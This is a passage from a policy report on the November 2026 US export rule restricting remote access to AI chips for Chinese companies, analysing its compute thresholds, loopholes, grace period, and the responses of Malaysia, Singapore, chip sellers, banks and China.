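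*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes more technical checks, designed for agreements between countries. Inspectors could tap the network between servers and put power sensors outside the chips, then use trusted chips of their own to analyse the measurements. If a company said that a cluster was only running a chatbot but was secretly training a model on it, the chatbot would run more slowly than it should, or the chips would use more power than the chatbot needed.

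Other researchers want to put a secure processor and tamper-proof casing around the chips so that the hardware could enforce rules about its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak for this, and that new chips could be necessary. These designs are still proposals and are probably years from widespread use.

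All of these checks need the data centre operator's cooperation, so they would not cover smuggled chips. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much compute, so a determined developer might manage with chips it already has at home.

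## November 2026: the US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a foreign data centre could rent any number of American AI chips to a Chinese company without telling the US government, unless it knew that the work was for weapons or military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on 16 November that changed this, and it took effect on 19 November. Supplying a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power now requires a US licence, even if the data centre is in Japan and its owner has no connection to the United States. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and it formally repeals the AI diffusion rule.

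### Reaching a rental through the chips

BIS regulates goods and has long treated cloud computing as a service, so the new section of the EAR, § 744.24, controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that provides significant computing power to or for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. D:5 has more than 20 members, including Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but the large rentals that journalists have found all involve Chinese companies.

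In the earlier example, a Chinese online retailer wants 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant. A server maker that knows about the plan needs a licence before it ships the servers to the Malaysian provider. If the provider signs up the retailer only after the servers arrive, the provider needs the licence, because it is changing what the chips are for. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty falls on whoever has the chips, including a company that took no part in the original sale. A data centre therefore can't avoid the rule by buying its servers second-hand.

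The usual EAR standard of knowledge applies, so awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. BIS also now requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. Its May 2025 guidance only recommended such checks.

The operator in the Malaysian hard-drive case would have needed a licence under this rule, because it knew that its tenant was Chinese. The maker of the servers might not have known. The rule puts a duty on the company most likely to know who the tenant is, which had no such duty in 2025. But that company also has a reason not to apply for a licence, because BIS may refuse the application and the tenant may leave.

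The requirement also covers indirect access. A Japanese provider can't avoid it by renting to a reseller in Singapore that it knows has a Chinese customer. But the test depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese minority stake in a Singaporean company or the nationality of its founders would not trigger the requirement on its own.

BIS also barred companies from relying on the EAR's *de minimis* provisions once they know of the restricted use. Those provisions can exempt a foreign-made product from US control if controlled American content is only a small part of its value. Without them, an American chip stays under control after someone builds it into a Taiwanese server.

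§ 744.24 does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS describes the rule's targets as overseas data centres, and an in-country transfer under the EAR takes place within a foreign country. A Chinese company could therefore still rent chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed, would let BIS regulate that rental.

### The threshold in chips

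The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies covered by the headquarters test. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

A provider could supply at most 758 of these chips without a licence. Nvidia's GB200 system puts 72 faster chips, each with a TPP of about 40,000, in one rack. Four racks have a total TPP of about 11.5 million, so a fifth rack would take the provider over the limit.

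If a Chinese developer ran 758 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform:

758 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one forty-third of 10²⁶, which this cluster would take more than ten years to reach, so the threshold is low enough to catch any frontier-scale run at a single site. The threshold is less effective against smaller runs, because the same cluster could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in just over four months and will be able to do more as training methods improve.

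All the reported rentals with chip counts would be above the threshold:

| Reported rental | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Beijing company, Malaysia, 200 servers | 25 million, if H100s | 2 |
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia, about 300 servers | 38 million, if H100s | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia, about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million, at B200 speed | 7 |
| Tencent, Japanese provider, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

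These figures assume that each customer's chips are in one data centre or in linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with two linked sites must count them together, but it can apparently count them separately if it unlinks them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

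It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers in one building. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's description refers to "companies". Suppose a Malaysian data centre has five unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each. The data centre needs a licence if the limit applies to their combined 2,500 chips, but not if it applies to each customer separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be among the main issues in the industry's comments.

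### One customer at several sites

A Chinese developer could also spread its rentals over unrelated providers. If it rented 758 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centres, it would have 7,580 chips, about ten times the threshold, and none of the providers would need a licence to serve it. Forty-three such rentals would give it about as many chips as a cluster that can reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

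Ten small clusters are less useful than one large one because the chips in ordinary training exchange results after every step, and connections between distant buildings are usually too slow for this. The developer could still run ten separate experiments, produce training data or serve customers, since the sites would hardly need to communicate. Each site could also train its own model of V3's size.

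A customer can also train one model across distant sites, with each site working alone for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. This might make the sites "linked", because the customer's software would combine their work. But each provider would know only about its own contract, and a provider with no reason to suspect that the other nine existed would lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

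To detect such an arrangement, BIS would need to compare the providers' customer records, but the rule does not require routine reports on rentals below the threshold. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal had the same weakness.

### Contracts that already existed

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. Applying by then is apparently not enough, so a provider still waiting for a decision from BIS will have to suspend the service or continue without a licence and risk a penalty.

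The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", probably because BIS can do little about chips that are already installed. Its authority depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer, and a provider that keeps serving the same customer may not be making one. An operator can keep its chips running, as BIS's May 2026 guidance already allowed, but under the new rule an operator with large Chinese customers may lose access to the next generation of chips.

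That threat is serious for a cloud company that plans to grow. It would matter less to an investment fund that owns a few hundred servers, has leased them out for five years and does not intend to buy more.

The grace period is also long enough for a whole training run. If all of Tencent's 15,000 B200s were already working in one cluster on 19 November, they could pass 10²⁶ operations by 13 February. A shorter period would have prevented this, but would have given honest providers very little time to investigate their customers and apply.

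### Recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. BIS considers them less dangerous than other AI systems. The exemption covers much ordinary business, since recommendation is one of the main uses of AI chips at Chinese internet companies.

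But the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the provider may not know. The Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to rank products and later use them to train a shopping assistant, which is a language model and probably does not count as a recommender system. The rental charge and the number of chips would stay the same, so the provider could not detect the change from either.

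A provider could look for differences in network traffic and memory use, although the experiment Heim and colleagues described did not test this method on customers who had reason to hide what they were running. If BIS accepts a customer's written statement as sufficient, the exemption will be easy to abuse.

### What BIS will do with applications

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, without presuming that it should approve or refuse them. It normally refuses applications from Chinese companies that want to own the same chips abroad, so ByteDance could have a better chance of renting 5,000 chips in Malaysia than of buying them for a subsidiary there.

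John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule is less strict than this suggests, because BIS can license large Chinese rentals.

How BIS uses this discretion will decide whether the rule mainly blocks rentals or mainly gathers information about them. If BIS approves some rentals, providers have a reason to apply, and BIS will learn who the customer is and how much computing power it wants before the service begins. BIS could also attach conditions, as it did to H200 sales to China in January 2026. For rentals, these could include utilisation reports, which would let BIS estimate the compute used in training.

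If BIS refuses nearly every application, honest providers will drop their large Chinese customers and stop applying. That would reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, but BIS would learn less about the ones who found another way to get it.

### Five countries

The other main part of the rule applies to all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

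The four Southeast Asian countries appear repeatedly in reports of Chinese rentals and smuggling, but Brazil does not. In its summary of the rule, BIS gives no separate reason for including Brazil.

The Malaysian operator that wants 60,000 H100s now needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian banks. Unlike the diffusion rule, the new rule sets no national allocation, so other Malaysian purchases would not limit how many chips the operator could buy. BIS can also ask about the building, the power supply and the customers before the chips leave the factory, when a front company is easiest to stop. Under the new rule, the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro-linked case would probably have had to explain its orders to BIS as well as to the manufacturer.

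Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence for their own data centres in the five countries. Instead, BIS receives monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exporter, reexporter or transferor of the chips must submit these reports, according to Morrison Foerster.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local competitors, but it has a regulatory purpose, since Washington can give orders to an American parent company. That is less reassuring for small companies, because anyone can register a company in the United States, so an American headquarters is weak evidence of honesty. The Houston and ALX Solutions smuggling cases both involved companies in the United States. The monthly reports will help only if BIS looks into unfamiliar names.

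The exemption also covers only the five-country requirement. An American provider in Malaysia still needs a licence under § 744.24 to supply a large Chinese customer:

| Provider and customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian provider in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| Malaysian provider in Malaysia, 2,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | Yes | Yes |
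| American provider in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American provider in Malaysia, 2,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese provider in Japan, 2,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | No | Yes |
| Japanese provider in Japan, 700 H100s for a Chinese developer | No | No |

BIS also added restrictions on chip manufacturing. A factory that makes or packages advanced chips must presume they are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to show that chips are not controlled for designers in countries that need a licence, and for some designers with parent companies there. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to get around the limits on buying Nvidia chips by setting up a design firm in Singapore and ordering its own accelerators from a factory in Taiwan.

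### Pressure on host governments

BIS cannot send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent, so the rule warns governments that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Commerce may restrict imports from those countries, impose new licence requirements for chips or lower their status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

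Import restrictions would affect businesses that have nothing to do with AI, so for a country that sells a lot to the United States, they could be a stronger incentive than the prospect of more chips. The threat might persuade a host government to require data centres to identify their tenants, which would give it the kind of list that Malaysia apparently lacked in 2025.

But BIS's summary does not explain what would count as tolerating evasion. A government that inspects its data centres and finds hidden Chinese tenants could worry that Washington will treat the findings as proof that it tolerated evasion. Washington would get more cooperation if it made clear that it would not penalise countries for reporting violations they had found themselves.

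### The end of the diffusion rule

The November rule removed the worldwide licence requirement from the regulations, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. Morrison Foerster says the repeal also covers several licence exceptions and the control on closed model weights. BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

Two parts of the diffusion rule survive. One is the exception that lets private manufacturers hold chips while they build servers for permitted customers. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that scope, § 744.24 might not have covered a chip that went directly from Taiwan to Japan.

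The control on weights might have been useful alongside the new rule, because it would have required a licence to send a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from Malaysia to China. Section 744.24 applies to the chips, so no general US rule on weights stops a developer from taking home a model it trained below the threshold or before the February deadline. BIS can still restrict the weights through the conditions of a particular licence.

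### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". The dispute matters to every provider that signed a Chinese customer before November 2026, because BIS can punish a past rental only if it was unlawful at the time.

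BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Sellers already needed a licence to supply chips for companies headquartered in China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023. BIS could argue that a provider that bought 2,000 chips to fill one Chinese company's order had bought them for that company, especially if the lease gave the customer sole use for five years.

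The providers can cite BIS's own opinions. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that in 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar data centres from offering this access before the new rule. BIS's 2023 request for comments and its May 2025 guidance mostly support that view.

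The House also acted as if BIS lacked this authority when 369 members voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant it. A provider's lawyer could reasonably argue that the vote implies BIS does not already have that power.

Providers have the better argument for ordinary rentals. That argument is weaker for a provider that lied to its supplier about who would use the chips, since the false statement could be an offence even if the rental was lawful. The history also matters for the new rule, because a provider might challenge BIS's authority to treat a change of cloud customer as a transfer of the chips. Wiley thinks the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but doesn't entirely reverse it.

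### Who wrote the rule

BIS announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Next Web that they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", Stan reports.

BIS gave no reason for this arrangement. Commerce had withdrawn one draft on worldwide chip sales in March and shelved another on Malaysia and Thailand, so the White House may have lost patience with the department. The timing also suggests political pressure. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. But work on the rule was not entirely new, since The Information's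 *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before its release that Commerce was completing it.

Who wrote the rule probably makes little difference to its legal force, since Commerce issued it under its own authority. It could matter more in practice, because BIS officials will have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system, and they may not know what the drafters intended. They also have to process the applications before 17 February.

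Johnson notes that the rule is 132 pages long and that Commerce imposed it under the 2018 export control law without first asking for comments. It took effect three days after it was filed, whereas companies had four months to comply with the diffusion rule. A partial exception gives shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive if they meet certain conditions. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

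BIS had good reason to move quickly on large rentals, because a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to reserve more chips, which some were already trying to do. The need for speed is a weaker excuse for leaving it unclear how to count the customers in a building, since BIS could have settled that with a worked example.

### What Washington will now see

BIS would have learned much more about where chips were under the diffusion rule, but the new rule should help it learn more about which Chinese companies are using them, provided that the people who have this information are willing to apply.

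| Situation | What BIS would have learned under the diffusion rule | What BIS should learn under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean company buys 5,000 H100s for its own use | The buyer and quantity, before shipment | Nothing |
| Malaysian operator buys 60,000 H100s | The inventory and customers, twice a year, if it had national authorisation | The buyer and quantity, before shipment |
| Tencent rents 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider in Japan | A certification from the provider, but no customer list | The customer and the amount of computing power, from a licence application |
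| Chinese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand | The buyer's certification for a small order | The purchase and the Chinese customer, from licence applications |
| Chinese developer rents 700 H100s in Japan | Nothing about the customer | Nothing |
| Malaysian provider leases 2,000 H100s that it bought in 2024 to a Chinese developer | Usually nothing | The customer, from a licence application |

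The new rule's threshold is much lower than the diffusion rule's, as the Thai example shows. A cluster of that size is enough for a run like V3's, which was far too small to trigger the diffusion rule's conditions on training. The provider must now apply before supplying the chips, so BIS could learn of the customer before training starts, though the application would not necessarily reveal what the customer planned to train.

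For chips with no declared Chinese user, however, the diffusion rule gave BIS more information than the current rules do. It required the largest authorised operators to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Today a company can move 5,000 H100s from Japan to Chile without notifying BIS, as long as it knows of no restricted customer. If the real customer is a Chinese developer using a Chilean front company, neither the purchase nor the rental will appear in BIS's licensing records. The diffusion rule would not have identified that developer either, but it would have given investigators the address of an unusually large cluster near Santiago.

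## How host countries, chip sellers and China responded

BIS can refuse a licence, but it cannot search a data centre or end a lease in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre state, so it depends on host governments, chip sellers and the banks that finance the purchases. In the weeks after BIS filed the remote-access rule, Malaysia and Singapore promised to cooperate, though Singapore also said that it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Some sellers and lenders went further and refused business that the rule still allows, while China threatened to retaliate.

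### Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor over that period, with about RM60 billion, and China contributed about RM38 billion, so Malaysia has good reason to avoid offending either country.

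Before November 2026, Malaysia's own controls covered the movement of chips. In 2025, under pressure from Washington, it began requiring permits for US-origin AI chips leaving the country. The rule lets Malaysia act against smugglers under its own law, but it doesn't affect a Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor, because those chips stay in Malaysia.

Four days before BIS filed its rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs. Officials could use these figures to calculate the largest training run each site could support. Johari did not mention tenants. In the hard-drive case, such a filing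 would have listed about 2,400 chips and a local operator, but not the Chinese developer using the chips.

Johari also said that day that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. He said he "cannot see what law" would apply if the company had bought GPUs for its own data centres. By 18 November, two days after the US announcement, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, and Johari was telling data centres to comply with the American rules. He still wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had reexported chips illegally, and added, "We cannot simply accuse." This was a fair point, since BIS made no finding of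 diversion when it put Megaspeed on the Entity List a few days later.

After that listing, Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data centre not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). The advice is broader than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of controlled goods but not the rental of floor space. The advice could also make the chips harder to find. Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If YTL evicted Speedmatrix, the servers might end up in a building that no official knew about, so it would be better to count them before any eviction.

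The Malaysian trade ministry also corrected the American list. BIS had placed three of the companies in Malaysia, but the ministry said one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian entity and neither operated nor rented space in any data centre there. Tan Ai Leng says it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Malaysia therefore seems to have at least some records of tenants, which it apparently lacked in 2025. Those records would still not identify a Chinese developer that had signed its lease through a local shell company.

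### Singapore

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. It does act against companies that break its own laws or use Singapore to get around foreign ones, and it can help American officials carry out checks, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). A week later, Wong said Singapore would also make sure companies met other countries' export control requirements. That is hard to reconcile with not enforcing them, unless he meant inspections and advice rather than prosecution.

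Singapore's chip cases have usually been about false declarations, which are an offence under its own law. In February 2025 its police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, received a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning. If a Chinese developer rents chips from a Singaporean company and nobody lies about it, prosecutors cannot bring this kind of case. Singapore's offer to help with inspections is more useful in that situation, as it was when BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025.

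Singapore's home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially the one into the server maker Supermicro, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Supermicro is an American company, so Singapore needed foreign help to investigate it, as Washington does with Megaspeed. The two governments have since agreed to keep communicating about both investigations, according to *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (AsiaOne, 2026).

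Sales figures overstate how many chips Singapore has. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were for use there. Most of the rest went straight from the factory to other countries. Wong thought Singapore could manage losing some of this trade and was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore.

His government therefore asked Washington for "trusted access" for legitimate companies. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior US official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). He did not announce an exemption from the licence requirement.

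### Sellers stop shipping

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro had told buyers about the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The report did not mention Brazil, which faces the same licence requirement. It relies on three unnamed people, and Singapore's deputy prime minister said the next day that his government had not confirmed the halt.

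Pausing shipments while companies apply for licences would be ordinary compliance. But the rule exempts American companies' own data centres from the country requirement, so a halt that included them would go further than the law requires. Providers complained that they did not know how to get a licence. One cloud executive described "sheer chaos in the region", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

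Sellers of Nvidia chips have also told neoclouds that they will not supply GPUs if any of the capacity will go to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to a CNBC report with two unnamed sources. Nvidia's own policy had been to refuse customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. For a Japanese provider with 10,000 H100s in Japan, the three standards would work like this:

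| H100s rented to a Chinese company | Nvidia's 50% limit | US rule | Sellers' reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700, for any commercial use | Allowed | No licence needed | Refused |
| 2,000, to train a language model | Allowed | Licence needed | Refused |
| 6,000, for product recommendations | Refused | No licence needed | Refused |

Operators are now looking for other users for chips meant for Chinese tenants. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s have gone on sale since the rule took effect, that Asian data centres are seeking American customers and that B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. Nanos and colleagues also write that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

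These sales create a new diversion risk. In the five countries, transferring the chips to a new owner generally requires a US licence, which makes a quick lawful sale difficult. An operator with idle servers and a loan to repay may be tempted to sell to a buyer who doesn't ask for a licence.

The effect on Chinese developers is harder to measure, because halted shipments may resume once BIS grants licences.

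### Banks ask for licences

Bridge Data Centres, a former Megaspeed supplier, belongs to the investment firm Bain. By 18 November, Citi and JPMorgan had reportedly added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). A week later, Bloomberg reported that four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, extra reviews or a lack of lenders, but it reported no cancellations (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*).

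The Bridge loan is $6.6 billion, about 85% of that total. *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives details of the smaller loans. One bank dropped out of a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, and a fund withdrew its support for a $300 million loan to a Thai data centre. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, faced more questions about a $480 million loan. TechSpot's account of the Aolani case is more serious. It reports that the company planned to lease computing power to ByteDance and that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit.

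Lenders have put more than $49 billion into Asia-Pacific data-centre companies since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026). The four delayed loans equal about 16% of that total. Beyond those four loans, lenders increasingly want proof of a US export licence before a borrower can draw money to buy advanced chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Banks have also delayed plans to share loans with other lenders because some borrowers may never get licences, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

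A bank that lends to a data centre is well placed to check the tenants. Their rent repays the loan, so the bank has a reason to read the leases, and it can withhold the money before any chips arrive. But it doesn't have to share what it finds with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and it can't check a buyer who doesn't need a loan.

### Why companies went further than the rule

A seller can lose much more from a sale that violates export rules than from refusing an order. Suppose a reseller would earn $1 million from an order, but a violation would cost it $50 million in fines and lost access to Nvidia's products. Refusing the order makes financial sense if the chance of a violation is more than about 2%. If another customer wants the same servers, the reseller loses even less by refusing.

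A complete ban on Chinese tenants is also easier to apply than the rule's threshold. A seller that allowed some Chinese tenants would need to know how many chips each one used, whether the provider's sites were linked, and whether a tenant had switched from a recommendation system to a language model. BIS has left some of these questions open. The seller would also have to keep checking after delivery, when it has little control over the provider. A ban is simpler to write into a contract, though providers may be no more honest about following it.

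Banks worry about the longer term, because a loan may take years to repay and a tenant may have to leave in February 2027 if BIS refuses a licence. If the borrower then defaults, the bank may be left with chips it can't sell locally without a US licence.

The timing probably made everyone more cautious, because the scandal over Jensen Huang was still fresh and a company that relied on a fine legal distinction risked becoming the next example. Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, the day BIS filed the Megaspeed listing, but people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that there was little sign of Nvidia holding back on the new rules.

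This caution reduces Chinese access to compute, but it may also reduce what BIS learns, as refusing every licence might. If sellers won't supply a provider with any Chinese tenants, the provider has little reason to apply for a licence and a stronger reason to hide the Chinese tenants it already has, as the operator in the hard-drive case did. BIS would learn more if sellers were willing to supply licensed providers with Chinese tenants.

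### What a host country gains and loses

The main benefit for a host country is continued access to American chips. A cooperative government may also avoid the import restrictions threatened under the rule, and it can use the information it collects for its own purposes. Malaysia, for example, would want to know who uses the chips in its data centres even if Washington did not ask, because the centres use a lot of land and electricity.

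Local companies bear most of the burden. Garekar writes that the exemption for American cloud companies creates a two-tier market in Singapore. Malaysian operators face the same disadvantage. Host countries also lose Chinese customers. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. This is a single anonymous estimate, and the former manager also said that some operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, so part of that capacity may have been speculative anyway.

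A host that defers to American rules also gives up some control over its own policy. If Malaysia told its data centres to follow whatever BIS decided, a change in Washington could close a lawful Malaysian business overnight, with no vote in Malaysia's parliament. Malaysia could avoid much of this problem by passing its own monitoring law. It could then set the reporting requirements, apply them to American and Chinese tenants alike and decide what to share with BIS. Washington would have less control over the details, but inspectors with authority under Malaysian law could enter the buildings.

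### China's reply

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it "firmly opposes" the rule and would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on it (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). In June, after BIS confirmed that the headquarters test still applied to chip sales, the commerce ministry had only urged Washington to correct its practices (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

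The stronger language came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so it may have been partly a negotiating position. The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be, and on 26 November Stan still described them as a threat.

The commerce ministry also accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. This is a fair description of the rule, which can require an American licence for a contract between a Chinese developer and a Malaysian provider involving chips made in Taiwan. Host governments may have some sympathy with the complaint, but Malaysia and Singapore did not join China in opposing the rule.

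China has also been reluctant to rely on American chips. It has promoted domestic alternatives, and in March 2026 there were signs that it might not go through with buying the H200s that BIS was willing to license. Yet its leading AI labs still depend heavily on Nvidia chips to train their flagship models, especially in the early stages, according to TechSpot. If China discourages imports while the United States restricts rentals abroad, those labs will have fewer places to train.

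Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, though the risk of American surveillance may deter them.

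## Which developers one country's monitoring still misses

The remote-access rule of November 2026 works best against a Chinese company that rents thousands of American chips from a provider that hopes to buy more of them. Other developers can still train a large model without the US government hearing about it beforehand. Some use chips that the US can't enforce its rules on, and others use American chips in ways that no rule restricts.

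### Six developers in December 2026

The table assumes an ordinary commercial model and a developer that announces nothing until training is over.

| Developer and chips | Would Washington learn of the run in time? | Could it stop the run? | Legal hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting 15,000 B200s in Japan | Yes, if the provider applies for a licence | Indirectly, by refusing the licence and threatening the provider's future supply | Remote-access rule (§ 744.24) |
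| Chinese company renting 700 H100s in Japan | No | Only with help from the provider or from Japan | None, unless the provider knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
| Chinese company using diverted chips in China | Only from intelligence or a criminal case | No | Export licensing and smuggling law, which can punish the sellers |
| Chinese company using Huawei chips in China | Only from intelligence or from the company itself | No | General Prohibition 10 on paper, and controls on Huawei's suppliers |
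| Chinese company renting chips in Virginia | Not routinely | Yes in practice, but no export rule covers ordinary commercial training | Surveillance law, emergency powers, and the Remote Access Security Act if it passes |
| French company using its own H100s in France | No | No, though BIS could block its next purchase | EAR jurisdiction over the chips, and the Entity List |

US officials are likely to learn about only the company with 15,000 B200s before training starts, and only if its provider's application is honest. The company with 700 H100s could train a model of V3's size without anyone having to tell BIS.

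The French company escapes notice because US rules depend on a buyer's location and headquarters, and France raises no concern on either count. An Emirati company would need a licence to buy the same chips, so BIS would know about the purchase but probably not about the training run. Rules based on location make sense for slowing China down, but they make less sense for finding out who is training powerful AI, since a French model could be just as dangerous in the wrong hands as a Chinese one.

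### Chips made in China

Compute oversight relies on a supply chain that the United States and its partners can regulate, and Huawei is the main exception. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, forecasts that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of its B300. Nvidia will therefore produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei that year.

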